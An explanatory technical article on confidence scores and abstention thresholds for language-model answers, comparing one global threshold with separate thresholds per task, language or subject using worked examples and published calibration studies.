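# Confidently Wrong AI Answers and Separate Abstention Thresholds for Each Type of Task

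## Confidence scores, abstention and task slices

In selective answering, an AI system shows users only some of its answers. It gives each answer a confidence score, which should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system shows the answer. Otherwise it abstains by replying "I don't know", deferring to a person or escalating the request to another system. Chow analysed this kind of reject rule in 1970. Interest has grown with large language models, which write fluent answers whether or not they are right.

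One system often handles many kinds of request, such as questions about a company's documents, programming tasks, safety decisions and messages in dozens of languages. A global threshold applies one value to all of them, which assumes that a score of 0.9 carries about the same risk in each. If the risk differs, the overall error rate can look acceptable while one group of users receives most of the wrong answers.

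### Ten answers and four outcomes

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None abstained, and all three were wrong, since PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

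With a threshold, a request can end in four ways, since the answer is right or wrong and the system gives it or withholds it. Giving a right answer and withholding a wrong one are both successes. Withholding a right answer deprives the user of some help. A wrong answer whose score cleared the threshold is a wrong-but-answered case. The PGGB replies would be examples if their scores had been high.

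Two ratios describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers, and selective error is the share of answered requests that are wrong. The table lists ten hypothetical answers, sorted by score, and each row gives both ratios for a threshold set at that row's score.

| Confidence score | Language of request | Answer | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
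| 0.98 | English | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | English | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Swahili | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.90 | English | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | English | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Swahili | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.71 | Swahili | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.64 | English | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | English | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.40 | Swahili | wrong | 100% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system answers six requests, five of them correctly, and withholds three wrong answers and one right one. Plotting selective error against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which need not be smooth. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two right answers but keeps the wrong answer scored 0.93, so selective error rises from 17% to 25%. The operator has to cut coverage to 20% to remove that error.

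The curve also shows why a single error rate is a poor way to compare two systems. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed or uses the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better.

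### Where the score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. A decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each option of a fixed question, which supplies a confidence score directly. Longer answers need a rule for combining the token probabilities, and the score depends on the rule. If twenty tokens each have a probability of 0.98, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.67 and averaging them gives 0.98.

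Operators without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A related method, P(True), measures the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. Another way to estimate confidence is to run the same request several times and count how often the same answer returns. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping differently worded answers that mean the same thing. A developer can also use labelled examples to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

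These confidence scores do not share a scale. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several of them on the same questions. On a set of science questions, one of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.32 for a True/False check, 0.38 for average token likelihood and 0.58 for summed token likelihood. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that stated and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in four larger models.

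A stated confidence of 0.9 also doesn't mean the same thing from every model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini both stated about 0.9 on average, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.50 and 0.84 respectively.

A more serious problem for a global threshold is that scores from one source can run too high on one type of task and too low on another. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suggest this. It gives confidence scores a grade from 0 to 1, based on how close the resulting decisions to trust or withhold an output came to perfect ones. On multiple-choice exams, raw token probability got a grade of 0.90 at thresholds below one third but only 0.54 above two thirds, which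 is consistent with scores that run too high and let errors through. On tool calls, where the model writes a command for other software, the grades were 0.28 and 0.80, which is consistent with scores that run too low and block good outputs. Length is a likely cause of the low scores, because multiplying many probabilities pushes the score of a long output towards zero. Probes on activations raised the overall grade from 0.53 to as much as 0.88 on tool calls and from 0.72 to 0.83 on the exams.

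No source of confidence scores is best in every case. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that each favour a different source (stated confidence, token probability or sample agreement), and finds that the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has a small example, with 50 questions per benchmark. For GPT-4.1 mini on graduate-level science questions, sample agreement correlated best with correctness, but stated confidence gave the better risk-coverage curve (an AURC of 0.30 against 0.44). On competition mathematics, the model got almost nothing right, and the few confidence statements that the software could read averaged 0.92.

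### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is necessary for a threshold to separate correct answers from wrong ones, while calibration is necessary only if the operator wants to read the score as a probability.

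The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. For example, the answers in the table above can be split into two bins. The six answers scored 0.80 or higher have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.83. The other four have an average confidence of 0.575 and an accuracy of 0.25. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.325, or about 0.17. With one answer per bin, the same data give an ECE of 0.35, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the binning is reported with it.

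AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct one scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Subramani and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time and a confidence estimator that always reports 0.5. Its ECE is zero because answers scored 0.5 are right half the time. But every answer has the same score, so any threshold accepts or rejects them all. An estimator that gives 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has a much worse ECE of 0.25, yet any threshold between those two values separates all the right answers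 from the wrong ones.

Trained systems show a milder form of the same failure. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide in advance whether to attempt a problem or delegate it. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. A version trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly on 87.8% of problems.

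The source of the score also affects discrimination. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. When Zhang and colleagues held coverage fixed, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

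### What recalibration can change

Recalibration means using labelled examples to remap confidence scores or choose the threshold again. Suppose an operator replaces every score in the table with its square, so 0.98 becomes 0.96, 0.80 becomes 0.64 and 0.40 becomes 0.16. With the same two groups of answers, ECE improves from 0.17 to 0.05.

The ten answers keep the same order, though. A threshold of 0.64 on the new scores accepts the same six answers that 0.80 accepted on the old ones, including the same error. If an operator leaves the threshold at 0.80, the system now answers four requests with one error, which is another point on the old curve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the general argument that, at a fixed coverage, applying an order-preserving map to the scores doesn't change which answers are accepted, so their accuracy cannot change.

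*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, measured both calibration and how well confidence scores separate correct decisions from errors. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one fitted constant before turning them into probabilities, cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the risk-coverage curves. When each model was restricted to the half of its decisions it was most confident in, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but OLMo-2-7B still had an error rate of 24.7%, which no choice of temperature could lower.

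With more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence score, because each score also depends on how close the runner-up options were. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes this point, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports almost no effect in practice. Methods that give every answer in a band the same score can do harm, because they erase the ranking within that band.

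### Thresholds in software and thresholds in prompts

Software can compare the score with the threshold after the model answers, so a score of 0.79 never passes a threshold of 0.80. The alternative is to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmarks. For example, the model could be told that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored worse than a system that never answers.

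Models responded even less in other experiments. Wang and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100, but the abstention rate barely changed, even though a model facing the highest penalty should answer only if it is 99% sure. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) reports that one vision-language model, InternVL3.5 30B, answered 100% of text questions when told to answer above 25% confidence and 99.8% when told to answer above 80%.

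Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, explains part of the confusion by separating the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the stated confidence threshold. Across 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were following the threshold. The effect of wording also varies widely between models. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

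Some evidence favors prompts. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, and that its own confidence predicted which questions it declined. But it did not apply the threshold literally. When the stated threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the same instruction until the experimenters reworded it. Zong and colleagues got good results from a prompt that combined payoffs, stated confidence and principles of honesty. At equal coverage, the prompt did better than a software threshold on stated confidence for two of three models. It did slightly worse on GPT-5 mini, where 35.5% of given answers were wrong, compared with 32.3% for the software threshold.

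So a prompt can make a model more cautious, sometimes where caution is warranted, but it does not let an operator set a specific coverage level, let alone a different one for each kind of request. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow such prompts better.

Software thresholds give that control, but they cannot make up for a poor confidence score. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold afterwards to each model's stated confidence, all ten models improved on Humanity's Last Exam, but they all still scored below zero, which is what a model would get by never answering. Developers can also train a model to abstain, but its coverage is then fixed once training ends. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a probe's score. At the same coverage, the error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage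 points lower than for models trained with three abstention methods.

### Slices and how they overlap

A slice is a defined part of a system's traffic, such as code requests, questions in Swahili, or answers that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model works from documents fetched for the question. A slice can have its own threshold only if the system can tell, when a request arrives, whether it belongs to that slice.

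In the table, the global threshold of 0.80 lets through four English answers, all right, and two Swahili answers, one of them wrong. Selective error is 17% overall, but 0% in English and 50% in Swahili. A separate English threshold of 0.64 would let through a fifth right answer without adding any wrong ones. In Swahili, the highest-scoring answer is wrong, so no threshold brings selective error below 50% unless it withholds every answer. Separate thresholds can correct for scores that run high or low in one slice, but not for wrong answers that score above right ones within it.

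Separate thresholds can, however, improve the curve for the traffic as a whole. Answering English requests with a threshold of 0.64 and no Swahili requests gives five answers with no errors, while a global threshold that passes five answers includes one error. Remapping each slice's scores separately preserves the order within each slice but can change the order between slices. Ten answers are far too few to set any threshold, and a certified threshold, for which a statistical test bounds selective error with a stated probability, needs many more. An overall ECE can completely miss miscalibration within slices. If answers scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time in one slice and 70% in another of equal size, the pooled gap is zero.

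Slices can differ even within one type of task. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than if it had answered none. Transferring from PopQA to TriviaQA only made the system too cautious.

Most requests belong to several slices at once. When a guard model, which classifies requests or outputs as safe or harmful, judges a message in Swahili, the case belongs to the safety slice, the Swahili slice and the smaller slice where they overlap. Suppose the system answers 1,000 safety decisions with 30 errors and 1,000 Swahili requests with 40. Both error rates look tolerable, but if 50 requests fall in both groups and 15 of the errors are among them, the selective error for Swahili safety decisions is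 30%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting abstention rates alongside accuracy for each class of problem, which would reveal this high error rate only if someone had defined Swahili safety decisions as a class.

Defining a slice for every combination soon leaves too few labelled examples in each. Five task types and twenty languages make 100 combinations, so 5,000 labelled examples divided evenly would give each combination 50.

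## One global threshold across 57 exam subjects

A shortage of labelled examples is a practical reason to keep one threshold for every slice. A stronger reason, from decision theory, is that under two conditions no set of separate thresholds has a lower expected loss than a single one. Several tests of those conditions use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology.

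### Why one threshold can be best

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while withholding it costs c. The system should answer when (1 − p)L ≤ c, which rearranges to:

p ≥ 1 − c/L

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong answer is as bad as five abstentions, c/L is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80. The score only has to put each answer on the correct side of 0.80. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference at this threshold, because the system answers either way.

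The derivation doesn't refer to slices. Total loss is the sum of the losses on single requests, so a rule that picks the action with the lower expected loss for each request also gives the lowest expected total for every slice. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If scores are calibrated within every group, the threshold that minimises expected loss is the same for all groups and depends only on the losses assigned to the two kinds of error. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), the distribution of scores doesn't affect the threshold either. The system abstains more often in a slice where most scores are low, but the threshold is the same.

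A single threshold leaves some types of task with higher error rates than others. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, which makes 0.90 the right threshold. If 1,000 general answers all score 0.99, 1,000 code answers all score 0.92, and the scores are accurate, the system gives all 2,000 answers and makes about 10 errors on the general questions and 80 on code. Withholding the code answers would be worse, even though their error rate is eight times as high, because it would replace 80 errors, which are as bad as 800 abstentions, with 1,000 abstentions.

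Requiring equal error rates is a different goal and leads to different thresholds. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that, in decisions about whether to detain defendants, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group if the false positive rate must be the same in all of them. Similarly, a promise that no slice will exceed, say, 5% selective error can require separate thresholds even with perfect scores, and keeping it may increase the overall loss.

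### How the argument fails

The argument depends on p being accurate in every slice and on penalties being the same everywhere. The first condition is never exactly met. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, and that such knowledge is impossible in practice. Inaccuracy in p matters for a global threshold when it differs between slices. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, but code answers with that score are right only 80% of the time. Giving one of those answers has twice the expected penalty of abstaining. If code answers reach 90% accuracy only at a score of 0.97, the right threshold for code is 0.97. In a slice where scores understate accuracy, the right threshold might be 0.82.

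The operator can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each slice on the original scores, or equivalently by remapping the scores within each slice and applying one threshold to the new scores. Remapping lets a single global threshold work, but it needs the same labelled data from each slice that separate thresholds would.

Remapping doesn't help with the second assumption. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention in one slice and 50 times as bad in another, Chow's rule gives thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98, even when the scores are perfect. With a threshold of 0.90 for both, an answer that is 92% likely to be right gets through in the second slice, where its expected loss is four times that of abstaining. Raising both thresholds to 0.98 withholds answers in the first slice that are 97% likely to be right. Losses differ most obviously in safety decisions, but they can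 also vary from request to request. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the loss from abstaining depends on the individual request, so each request has its own threshold.

### A pooled error rate that moves with the traffic

Many operators set a limit on selective error instead of assigning costs. If they measure this error only across all traffic, it depends on the mix of requests. The table shows a hypothetical system that has answered 10,000 requests at one global threshold. In the last two columns, code requests replace 2,000 of the general requests, while the error rate within each slice stays the same.

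| Slice | Selective error | Answers before | Errors before | Answers after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2% | 7,000 | 140 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Code | 11% | 2,000 | 220 | 4,000 | 440 |
| Multilingual | 12% | 800 | 96 | 800 | 96 |
| Safety | 20% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| All | | 10,000 | 496 (4.96%) | 10,000 | 676 (6.76%) |

The system met a 5% error limit before the change and exceeded it afterwards, although the model and the threshold stayed the same. A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real decline in performance. If all 2,000 code requests became general ones and the error rate on general requests doubled to 4%, the pooled error would stay at 4.96%. Small categories also have little effect on the pooled error. If safety errors doubled from 40 to 80 in the original mix, 40% of safety decisions would be wrong, but the pooled error would rise only to 5.36%.

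Different error rates don't prove that a global threshold is wrong, as the example of the 80 code errors showed, but they can reveal scores that are too high. If scores are accurate, every answer above a threshold of 0.90 has at least a 90% chance of being right, so selective error should not exceed 10% in any slice, except by chance. If the system in the table used a threshold of 0.90, chance could explain why its code slice exceeds 10%, but not why its safety slice reaches 20%, so the safety scores must be too high.

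### Errors that cancel across subjects

Pooling can hide miscalibration in the same way. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) measured this in two 2023 language models, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Google's PaLM2-Large, using MMLU and XNLI. XNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another and covers 10 genres in each of 15 languages.

LLaMA-65B's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on MMLU as a whole than in most of the 57 subjects, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. For one group of five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, but each subject's own ECE was higher, and virology's was 3.5 times the pooled figure.

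Part of that gap is probably noise. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) lists between 91 and 1,534 questions per MMLU subject, with a median of 173. For the median subject, ten equal bins would hold about 17 answers each. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, which adds to ECE even when calibration is perfect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the curves jagged, but they report the same pattern on XNLI, which has larger samples.

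The thresholds were chosen using a precision curve, which shows, for each possible threshold, the share of answers scored above it that are right. This share is one minus selective error. If the curve is at 0.8 for a threshold of 0.5, then 80% of answers scored above 0.5 are right. An operator who wants 90% precision looks for the threshold where the curve reaches 0.9. Unlike ECE, the curve doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

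Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, as a "recalibrator" that predicts a slice's precision curve from 20 of its questions, without the answers. They trained it on 20,000 artificial slices, made by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and used labelled answers to compute the true curve for each. They penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate lets wrong answers through. With equal penalties, the success rate described below fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

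The test used 2,000 new mixtures. A threshold succeeded on a slice if at least 90% of the answers above it were right. The table gives the share of slices where each method succeeded, with recall in brackets. Recall is the share of right answers that were above the threshold.

| Source of the threshold | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve from pooled data | 0.64 (0.88) | 0.59 (0.51) | 0.55 (0.71) |
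| One curve averaged over domains | 0.78 (0.84) | 0.80 (0.41) | 0.55 (0.71) |
| 20 labelled questions from the slice | 0.47 (0.86) | 0.40 (0.48) | 0.38 (0.68) |
| Recalibrator, 20 unlabelled questions | 0.85 (0.80) | 0.89 (0.39) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| True curve of the slice | 1.00 (0.85) | 1.00 (0.51) | 1.00 (0.70) |

### How much the separate thresholds gained

Two thirds of the usually cited rise in PaLM2-Large's success rate on MMLU, from 64% to 85% of slices, came without separate thresholds. Li and colleagues reached 78% by averaging the subjects' curves, which still gave a single threshold for every slice, but a stricter one. Separate thresholds added another 7 percentage points and lowered recall by 4 points. XNLI gives better evidence for separate thresholds, because averaging the curves made no difference there, while the recalibrator raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. On XNLI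 domains absent from its training, the recalibrator had a success rate of 74%, compared with 63% for the pooled curve.

The result reversed for a smaller model, LLaMA-30B. The single threshold from the averaged curve succeeded on 72% of MMLU slices with a recall of 0.32, compared with 68% and 0.26 for the recalibrator. At a 95% target, the success rates were 94% and 52%, although the single threshold let through only 9% of the right answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the recalibrator had few examples to learn from because the less accurate model rarely reached 95% precision on any slice.

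The true curves show what separate thresholds could achieve with perfect information. Thresholds set from these curves met the target on every slice, by definition, and recall was at most 3 points lower than with the pooled curve. Most of the recall lost with the recalibrator was therefore due to error in estimating the curve.

The method that Li and colleagues call "Empirical" used the same 20 questions as the recalibrator, but with the right answers attached. Even so, it met the target on only 47% of slices, far fewer than the pooled threshold did. Twenty answers are too few to tell 85% precision from 90%. If the true precision is 85%, a sample of 20 will still contain at least 18 right answers about 40% of the time. Searching many thresholds for one that appears to pass makes this worse, because some pass by luck. A threshold set from a couple of dozen labels can therefore be less reliable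 than the global one it replaces.

The recalibrator could work with 20 questions because it only had to recognise the subjects from them. It had already learned from thousands of labelled answers how confidence relates to accuracy in each subject. Five questions were enough for a success rate of 0.81.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on expected cost, which Chow's rule minimises, and the differences were small. They set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of abstaining at 0.4 or 0.6. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU with an abstention cost of 0.4, the average cost per question was 0.169 with the pooled curve, 0.157 with the recalibrator and 0.150 with the true curve. In the other five combinations of model, dataset and cost, the recalibrator lowered the average cost by 0.001 to 0.010. The thresholds from 20 labelled questions gave costs within 0.01 of the recalibrator's in every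 case.

This is because answers near the right threshold carry about the same expected penalty whether the system gives them or withholds them. A slightly misplaced threshold therefore does little harm when the penalty for errors is small, and this test penalized a wrong answer at most 2.5 times as much as an abstention. At that maximum, giving an answer whose chance of being right is five percentage points below the threshold adds an expected penalty of an eighth of an abstention. If a wrong answer is penalized 50 times as much as an abstention, the same mistake adds 2.5 abstentions. So the experiment supports separate thresholds for strict precision targets, but provides little evidence about the high-penalty cases where they might help the most.

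### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues tested models that are now old and left instruction-tuned models to future work. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may change the pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are more accurate on MMLU than their base models but worse calibrated. With such models, confidence scores may be too high even in the pooled data, so an operator might notice the problem sooner.

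Newer models are still overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether supplied answers were true. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. A global threshold on these scores would be too lax for the logic problems and too strict for the reading questions.

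The same study contains the best evidence that this problem may shrink. To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also had to state their confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%, so the models were underconfident. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their overconfidence also rose less than a quarter as fast with difficulty. If confidence tracked accuracy that well on every task, one threshold might be enough for tasks that share the same penalties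 for wrong answers and for abstaining. But this test used only one type of question, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested whether recalibrating by topic beats recalibrating on pooled data. They scored answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MMLU and three other sets of questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On MMLU, pooled recalibration cut the score from 0.233 to 0.137, and recalibration by topic cut it to 0.127. The extra benefit from using topics was larger on PopQA, where it lowered the score from 0.148 to 0.114. Topics helped on all four sets, but pooled recalibration accounted for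 most of the improvement.

Errors also cancelled within a single topic. Among computer security answers that the topic-based method scored between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks like good calibration. Fedorova and colleagues then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it had not. The comparison covers fewer than 100 answers, but it illustrates a point from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), that a calibrated score need not be close to the true risk in each case. A threshold of 0.70 for computer security would accept both groups, and a threshold of 0.80 would reject both.

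Subject may not be the most useful way to group questions. Fedorova and colleagues got better Brier scores on three of the four sets when they recalibrated using only features of the written reasoning, such as expressions of uncertainty, than when they used topics. They measured the quality of the probabilities and did not test how many errors would pass a threshold.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on 1,172 school science questions, using thresholds meant to keep selective error below 10%. In their first comparison, a global threshold and separate thresholds for each domain gave identical results, and they conclude that separate thresholds add nothing when the traffic stays the same. The comparison can't support that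 conclusion, because the dataset listed only one domain and the "separate" thresholds were therefore a single threshold.

Salem and colleagues' second comparison resembles the invented example of 10,000 answers. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, set thresholds on an equal mix, and then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The global threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With separate thresholds, the figures were 0%, 0% and 11%. They defined difficulty by the same score that the thresholds used, which could exaggerate the effect. When they defined it by another model's score, the global threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds exceeded it in 2% to 7%.

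Some of that advantage comes from greater caution. For Qwen in the first version, average selective error was 3.4% with separate thresholds and 9.9% with the global one, and a stricter global threshold would also have broken the limit less often. In another test, a method designed to keep every group under the limit at once never exceeded it in 500 trials for Qwen or Llama, but its caution reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

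A threshold can also become wrong when only the prompt changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen using an ordinary prompt. When the prompt instead asked Qwen to reason step by step, the same threshold gave a selective error of 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold reduced the error to 6.7%, but coverage dropped from 67% to 36%. Requests that use different prompts may therefore need different thresholds, even if they cover the same subject.

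### When a stricter threshold hurts a group

Raising the global threshold to reduce errors in one slice can increase average accuracy while making one group worse off, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are female, so a classifier of hair colour tends to fail on blond men.

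Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the threshold went up. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell for the worst group, usually blond men, because the classifier was wrong about them more often when it was more confident. Results for the worst group were mixed on the datasets of bird photographs, chest X-rays and online comments. On MultiNLI, which has the same kind of task as XNLI, every group gained, but not equally. When the system answered only half of all questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

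Jones and colleagues explain this with margins. The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong, where a confidence of zero means a pure guess. A confidently wrong answer has a large negative margin. A threshold of τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves the right answers above τ and the wrong ones below −τ. Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those that remain:

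accuracy at τ = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins of a large group follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a threshold, 84% of its answers are right. A threshold of 1 keeps 52% of all its answers, made up of 50% that are right and 2% that are wrong, so accuracy rises to 96%. Suppose a small group's curve has the same shape but is centred on −0.5. Its accuracy starts at 31%. The same threshold keeps 38% of its answers, made up of 7% that are right and 31% that are wrong, so accuracy falls to 18%. If the small group makes up a tenth of the questions, overall accuracy still rises from 79% to 90%.

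Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold always helps a group whose accuracy before any abstention is above 50% and always hurts a group whose accuracy is below 50%. A group above 50% can still fall further behind other groups, as the worst group in MultiNLI did.

Separate thresholds would not have solved the problem in these experiments. Jones and colleagues defined each group partly by the correct label, so the system could not have identified photographs of blond men without the correct hair colour, which was what it had to predict. Even if it could have identified them, a higher threshold for that group would only have lowered accuracy on the group further.

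Changing the model worked better. Jones and colleagues retrained the classifiers with group DRO, a method that minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Accuracy before abstention became more similar across groups, and stricter thresholds then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. The method needs group labels only during training. Two groups in MultiNLI still lost accuracy at very high thresholds, but when the researchers checked 20 of the most confident examples from those groups, 17 were mislabelled in the dataset.

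## Answers based on retrieved documents

Exam subjects are only one way to group questions by risk. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a stored collection of documents, called an index, and puts the best-matching passages into the model's prompt. The risk can then depend more on the retrieved passages than on the subject. Two questions on the same subject can carry very different risks if the search finds the answer to only one of them.

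### How a retrieved answer goes wrong

The document with the answer may be missing from the index, or the retriever may miss it and return irrelevant passages. The retriever may also return passages that contradict each other. Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model can misread it or combine two facts wrongly.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides in the video game Minecraft. The correct answer is 4, but the document index predated the item, and the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor did not exist and would provide 0 points.

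Qwen3's reply reads as smoothly as one copied from the correct page, so a reader can't tell from the wording that a document was missing. Token probabilities can also fail to reveal the problem, because they measure how likely the wording is given the prompt, and a misleading passage can make a wrong answer likely. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank's support system in which a question about the payment deadline for one type of card can retrieve similar documents on several subcategories. A model that copies the deadline from the wrong document may give every token a high probability.

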